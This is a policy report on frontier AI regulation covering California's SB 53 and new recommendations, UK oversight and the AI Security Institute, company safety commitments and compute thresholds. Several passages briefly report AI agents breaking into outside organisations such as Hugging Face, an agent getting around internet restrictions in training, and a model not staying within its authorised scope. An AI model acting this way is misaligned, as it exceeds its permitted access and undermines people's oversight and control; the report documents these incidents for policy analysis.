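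In their Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also support SB 53, calling it a critical first step, but they say that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up the field of organisations able to evaluate models and assess developers' claims, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and might then advance very quickly. Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

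Bailey's argument is more persuasive for safety planning than for emergencies. A published framework lets outsiders criticise a company's methods before anything goes wrong, but it cannot help officials stop an AI agent that is already attacking banks. SB 53 gives those officials no power to intervene, and they might not even receive a report.

Newsom had already moved towards stronger rules in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

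Under the recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and independent testing would be compulsory from training to deployment. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The wider scope would probably matter more than the shorter deadline, since no deadline applies to an attack that developers don't have to report. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that work.

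In June, CSIS observed that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a kill switch. Five months later, California's experts proposed bringing it back in a different form. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and officials could order them to do so. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order when the danger passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

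These proposals address all three of Carnegie's concerns, but they give up much of the flexibility that Bailey defends. Companies could still choose their own methods above the baseline, but the baseline would be a prescriptive rule, and the state would have to revise it often enough to keep up with the models.

The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts, and it was not due back until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would block the new duties on audits and incident reporting.

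## How does the United Kingdom oversee frontier AI without a frontier AI law?

The United Kingdom has no law written for frontier models and no regulator for the companies that build them. Instead, existing regulators supervise how banks, hospitals and other organisations use AI, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models with their developers' consent. The government promised a law in July 2024 but had not introduced one by the end of November 2026. By then, Parliament was debating a narrower clause on AI agents, which the government had added to a cybersecurity bill.

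### Five principles and the regulators that apply them

The 2023 white paper left existing regulators to apply its five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a harmful decision. For example, if a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already supervises the bank and understands lending, can ask whether the model treats customers fairly and whether they can contest a refusal.

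At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Some of them told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that new legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

The system is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose a criminal abroad uses an American company's model to break into a British bank and copy its customers' records. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that frontier models can help attackers turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours. The police could look for the criminal. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, could investigate whether the bank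 and its senior managers took reasonable steps to guard against the attack. In November 2026 they and the Bank of England proposed guidance for financial firms on such attacks, but it adds no new rules. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, could also act against the bank, because the law requires appropriate security for personal data (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*).

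None of these regulators has a general power to act against the developer for releasing a model that is good at hacking. The Treasury can designate important technology suppliers as "critical third parties", which the financial regulators then oversee. But that oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. If the Treasury designated the developer because banks depended on its customer-service model, regulators could examine that service, but not a criminal's use of the same model. The rules therefore put pressure on potential victims to defend themselves, but do little to make the developer prevent misuse.

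### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

In February 2025, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and serious crime. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models. Its staff can then give a model dangerous tasks and try to get around its safeguards before its release. If the results are bad, AISI can tell the developer, brief ministers or publish what it found. It has no power to make the developer fix a problem or delay a release.

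AISI's experts use this access to measure models' hacking ability, tracking the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without human help. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI first found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over two years, doubling every five months makes the tasks about 28 times as long, compared with eight times at the earlier rate. Test tasks are usually simpler than a real company's network, so this is better evidence of how fast the models are improving than of how much damage they could do today.

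The legal position is much weaker than the science. In its AI safety report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

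Another government can also cut off AISI's access. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), attributes the resumption to work with developers and the US government. A British law requiring developers to provide access might not have prevented the interruption, because it could not cancel an American restriction.

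The budget that month gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This should pay for more tests, but developers can still refuse them.

### The bill that has not arrived

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate requirements for those developers. Ministers described the planned scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, one witness expected this scope to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

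The government intended to hold a public consultation first, but repeatedly delayed it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, thought a draft bill could appear by April or May 2026 if the consultation began in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. In mid-November 2025 a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the consultation would appear, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. Narayan was asked for the bill's timetable in January 2026 and replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In July a minister answered a Lords question on AI legislation by pointing to AISI and to a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*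 (2026).

The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government would not support his bill but had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to especially dangerous systems (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Some peers wanted emergency powers to shut such systems down (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

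On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry covered the development and use of AI in general, so the law it wanted was much broader than the one the government had promised. By October ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

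### Why wait?

The government's main argument is that AI has too many uses for one set of rules. In February 2026 Narayan wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). Ministers also want regulation to encourage economic growth. The Conservative government that wrote the white paper took a similar view. Lord Harper, who served in it, told the Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and that he did not support a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

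Others worry that stricter rules would leave Britain waiting for new technology. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary on the government's plans, argues that the country depends on American and Chinese models and needs them quickly, partly to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the British figure. The higher EU figure fits her concern better, although the AI Act is only one of several EU laws that could cause delays.

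Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, opposes waiting. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), he argues that there is an economic, social and psychological need to act, and quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that current policy is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The Commons committee makes a related economic argument. It says AI could add up to £400 billion to annual output after ten years, but believes that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

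The government's argument for regulating AI at the point of use works for the bank's loan model, because the bank chooses how to use the model and a regulator already supervises the bank. It fails in the hacking example, where the user is a criminal who will ignore the rules and the regulated company is the victim. Only the developer could have made the model harder to misuse before the attack, and no British regulator is responsible for making developers do this.

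The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would provide the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

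Keeping AISI separate from the regulator seems sensible, because developers might share less with AISI's researchers if the same organisation could punish them. Enforcement abroad is the harder problem. The committee acknowledges that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

### A clause in the cybersecurity bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, updates 2018 rules on how essential services, such as energy and water suppliers, protect themselves against cyberattacks. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the bill from its original sponsor, a department that no longer exists. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that the government proposed 64 amendments. Lord Tarassenko sought three more on statutory powers for AISI, citing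 the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Another peer wanted a single cyber regulator, which the government opposed.

Narayan announced on 12 October that the government would "explore" strengthening the bill to address AI systems that evade human oversight. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but the announcement did not legally require them to comply.

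The government then proposed a clause on AI, and accounts differ on how much it covers. Smith, writing before the Lords examined it, described very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She wrote that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. She objected that Parliament would have little time to scrutinise such a significant change.

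*Cyber security*, an opinion article by Miller, who heads a company that monitors AI agents, describes the clause as a more modest power. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When MPs debated the bill in November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also complains that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all, although these give the earliest warning. His company's product would benefit from stricter rules, but his point about near misses is sound.

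If Smith is right, the clause would give Britain its first real legal power over frontier developers. Even then, it might not cover the hacking example, because the bank was not using the model that attacked it.

The bill had still not become law by 30 November. Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham thought AI tools had probably helped the attackers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises an amendment requiring a review of whether the bill's rules should also cover government services, and announces a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair.

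AISI's directors had also warned Burnham in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham made the letter public and called for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The agreement would include independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. Within Britain, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations.

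## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

British oversight of frontier AI and much of US federal policy depend on developers keeping their promises. The largest developers have so far published most of the documents they promised, but have shown much less about how they protect their models from theft. By mid-2026, four of them had weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

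### What did the companies promise?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple did so in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight promises. The companies promised to test their models, with outside help, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model parameters from hackers and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research how AI could harm society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

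The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel them. But the first seven signatories limited the commitments to future models more powerful than any then available, which excluded OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The commitments also did not set a level of risk at which a company would withhold a model.

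The Seoul commitments of May 2024 filled that gap. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Samsung, France's Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more companies have joined since. The signatories repeated most of the White House promises. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which the risks from its models would be "intolerable", explain how it chose them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

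AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, including what a company should do when a model reaches a threshold. The company adds safeguards, reassesses the risk, and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", it agrees "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can break into a power grid's control systems unaided. If tests show that its new model can do this, and no safeguard reliably prevents it, the company has promised to abandon the model, whatever its rivals are doing.

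This is stricter than anything in the US state laws. But the company chooses the threshold, assesses the risk and decides whether the model has passed, with advice from governments and other outsiders only "as appropriate". The company's approach may also "evolve", as long as it explains the change publicly. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

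### How did the White House signatories score?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

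The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

Results also varied widely between promises. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger the White House listed, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies did worst at protecting parameters from theft, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible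 if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) They did best at marking AI-generated content, where the score was 92 per cent, but this overstates how well the companies did because those with no audio or image models received full credit.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its parameters well and have good reasons not to say how. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof of what they did. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

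The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored much higher than the eight that followed, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The researchers criticise the White House for wording the commitments vaguely and creating no way to monitor the results.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

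The Seoul promise included publishing a safety framework by 10 February 2025, which is easy to check. Nine days after that deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced grades for all 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft, but gave several companies credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion and are based largely on the companies' documents, so a company could get a good grade for a framework it then ignores.

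Some companies were still catching up. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, listed companies' policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list included only a draft from xAI and no framework from the Chinese company 01.AI, which had joined the Seoul promise after the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, while 20 had made the promise.

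Mistral and Z.ai, both original signatories, had still not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were almost 16 months late. This is the clearest broken commitment in the record, and no authority could penalise either company for it.

The index covers much more than the Seoul promises. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and five companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the seven developers in the index that signed at Seoul, with their scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

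| Company | White House promises, evidence to December 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Published safety framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | 1.12 | 0.88 | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes |
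| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

The index also covers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which signed China's domestic commitments instead. Both scored below 1 in July. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, so the small declines among the top-scoring companies mean little, but xAI's score fell by almost half.

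The leading companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+ and OpenAI and Google each earned a B-. Anthropic's safety framework received a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google's a C. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

These grades depend heavily on judgement, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute also has views of its own, and one of its ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company endorsed its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The reviewers had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting parameters, so the reviewers could not assess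 it. This makes the promise to protect parameters, which had the worst score in the White House study, one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic will now only consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

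The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If a less careful rival is a month behind, pausing might delay a dangerous capability by only a month, and the company that paused would then have less influence over how others used it.

The argument is serious, but the new policy's condition lets Anthropic carry on in a close race, which is when the pledge to pause was most needed. A company has the strongest reason to carry on then, whereas it loses little by pausing when it has a long lead. If every leading developer adopts the same condition, each can cite the others as its reason for not stopping.

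One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind and Meta have also backed away from pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a durable alternative.

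Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI leading to catastrophe at roughly 25 per cent, which makes the change harder to defend. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies. They considered it the most detailed, and it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic has dropped the part of its policy that could hurt the company most, but it has kept the parts that help outsiders see what it is doing.

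It is unclear whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. They make no exception for competition, so a company that continued with an intolerably risky model because of a rival would be doing what it had promised not to do. But the company could reply that the commitments allow it to change its approach if it publicly explains why.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepared its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for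 several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI went further in September. It stopped a training run in which an agent had got around its internet restrictions, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The same month it shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

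Competition does not rule out restraint, since companies accepted these delays even though such delays set them back in a close race. But most of the pauses followed a failure of the company's own controls, and the companies chose what to stop and when to resume. Under the Seoul commitments, a company is instead supposed to stop when a model reaches a threshold that the company set beforehand. OpenAI's shelved release comes closest to this, because the company acted on test results before the public had the model.

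The companies were also under growing pressure from regulators. By August the European Commission could fine them and California's attorney general could sue them for breaking their own frameworks, so it is hard to tell how far the pauses were voluntary.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals also do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

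### From promises to law

Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Much of the later regulation resembles them. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. California now requires these frameworks, and they are central to the EU's Code of Practice. Because the frameworks already existed, legislators could see that requiring them was workable, and companies had less reason to resist. The laws also make particular authorities responsible for enforcement, which addresses one of the faults Wang and colleagues found in the White House commitments.

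The EU's Code kept the most demanding promise, to withhold a model whose risk is too high, but the three US state laws left it out.

Leading developers are most likely to keep promises that require little sacrifice. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and may even help a company's reputation. Abandoning a valuable model could cost billions and might achieve little if competitors carried on, and under a voluntary promise a company can't be sure that they would stop too. The White House Accord of September 2026 has the same weakness, even though it calls for an outside auditor. A law that applied to every developer in a country would assure each of them that its domestic rivals would also have to stop, but not its foreign ones.

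## Which models, companies and countries do the rules reach?

None of the laws covers every developer of a capable model. The EU and the US states select models mainly by training compute, while China regulates whatever a company offers to the public. Each jurisdiction's rules apply to a foreign developer only if it has some link to that territory. The largest American developers fall under several of these laws, but a small company or the publisher of an efficient open-weight model may have few duties anywhere.

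### How large must a model be?

| Jurisdiction | Size of model or company | Link to a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²³ operations for basic duties, as a guide; 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk; the Commission can designate smaller models | Makes the model available on the EU market |
| California | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | No territorial clause; depends on the state's jurisdiction over the company |
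| New York | Same as California | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Illinois | Same as California | Users in the state can reach the model, on one law firm's reading |
| China | No threshold | Offers a service to the public in mainland China |
| UK | No frontier AI law | None |

The lower EU threshold comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* compares this to the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is small enough to run on a phone. At the time, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, The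 Stack reported. The guidelines allow some models above the threshold to be excluded and some below it to be included, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the act.

A developer can contest the presumption triggered by reaching 10²⁵ operations. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is far less capable than the most advanced models. The heavier duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

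In the three US states, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts a training run meant to exceed that number, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's legislators had first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and included some models below the compute threshold. They narrowed the bill on both points to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

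The Trump administration's voluntary testing framework of June 2026 sets no numerical threshold for the models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

### Working out which law applies

A standard rule of thumb gives a rough figure for training compute:

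compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³):

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

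This is almost five times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California's law does not apply to it, however rich its developer is. That could change, because the states also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer used another 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10²⁶.

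Suppose a start-up has raised billions from investors but had only $80 million in revenue last year. It trains a model with a trillion parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes systemic risk here too, since its act applies regardless of revenue. In California the start-up is a frontier developer, so it must publish a basic report and tell the state about critical incidents. It doesn't need a safety framework, because its revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it will become one in 2028, perhaps long after the model's release.

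California's legislators used revenue to spare smaller companies, although it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need another law.

The EU and California also differ on companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a company takes a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. Under the EU guidelines, the company would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original compute. It used 22 per cent, so the original developer alone remains responsible. California counts both rounds of training, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Under the statute's wording, the second company seems to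 have trained a frontier model, although neither company used enough compute on its own to do so.

### Why compute is an unreliable test

Compute thresholds can miss a model that is as capable as the ones they cover but was trained with less compute. Companies with little computing power have the most reason to look for ways to build such models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet DeepSeek, also Chinese, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

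DeepSeek's 2026 models show how much training computation a developer can save. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, and only the active parameters count in the formula. It would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that activates at most 16 billion parameters and performs about as well, which the company attributes partly to better training data. That model could be trained on about 104 trillion tokens before reaching the same threshold. The performance comparison rests on DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before their final training. If those results are accurate, a developer could match a model that the EU presumes to be risky while staying well below the threshold.

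Distillation can have a similar effect. A developer uses the answers of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one, which picks up much of the teacher's ability at a much lower cost. California's definition counts the compute used to train the small model and any model it started from, but does not mention the compute used to train a separate teacher. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the provision because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful that a rule on distillation would not cover.

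A bill in Michigan would instead set thresholds for spending, covering a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on training models over the previous 12 months. Developers would find it harder to avoid these thresholds by keeping the final training run cheap, because earlier experiments often cost far more than that run. The bill would still miss a company that cheaply obtained most of its model's ability from another developer's model.

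Officials also have to know how much compute a developer used. Developers of closed models often publish neither parameter nor token counts, so outsiders cannot apply the formula. In May 2026, Epoch AI's data contained only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

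That conclusion is doubtful, because Epoch AI can only count models whose compute it can estimate. According to Epoch, earlier trends pointed to about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Either the trend has slowed sharply or, more likely, developers have trained many such models without publishing enough for anyone to count them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California has no register of the developers its law covers. The state might therefore not notice if a company wrongly decided that it was below the threshold.

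The EU's combination of a presumptive threshold and a power to designate models is better than a fixed threshold alone, because officials can add an efficient model that falls below it. But the test for designation compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a specialised model that was excellent at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else might not qualify unless the Commission could show that its impact was as great. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered when it makes its yearly recommendations on the state's definitions.

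### What connects a foreign developer to each law

The EU's rules cover a developer in any country once it makes its model available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. They can also cover a developer that uses its model internally, if that use is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, an American company could be covered if it used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Spain.

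China's Interim Measures apply to foreign companies that serve the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it. The Measures do not define the term, but the law firm Pillsbury expects it to mean blocking access from the mainland. Blocking access protects China's internet but gives the foreign developer no reason to change the model it offers elsewhere.

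New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It exempts the state's universities when they do academic research on AI models. California's act has no such clause, and its drafters wrote it to apply beyond the state's borders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But to fine a foreign company, California would still need a court with jurisdiction over it, which usually requires some connection to the state, such as an office or customers there. That connection is easy to show for a company in San Francisco but harder for one in Hangzhou that has only posted a model online for download.

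### A Chinese model that anyone can download

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one such file. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that, at its highest effort setting, the model beats all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks and matches the best closed models on many measures.

In China, DeepSeek must complete a filing for a public chatbot or API that runs on the model. It is less clear that publishing the model's parameters counts as a "service" under the Measures. A Shanghai company that downloaded the parameters and launched its own public chatbot would have its own duties under Chinese law, but a company in Brazil serving Brazilians would not.

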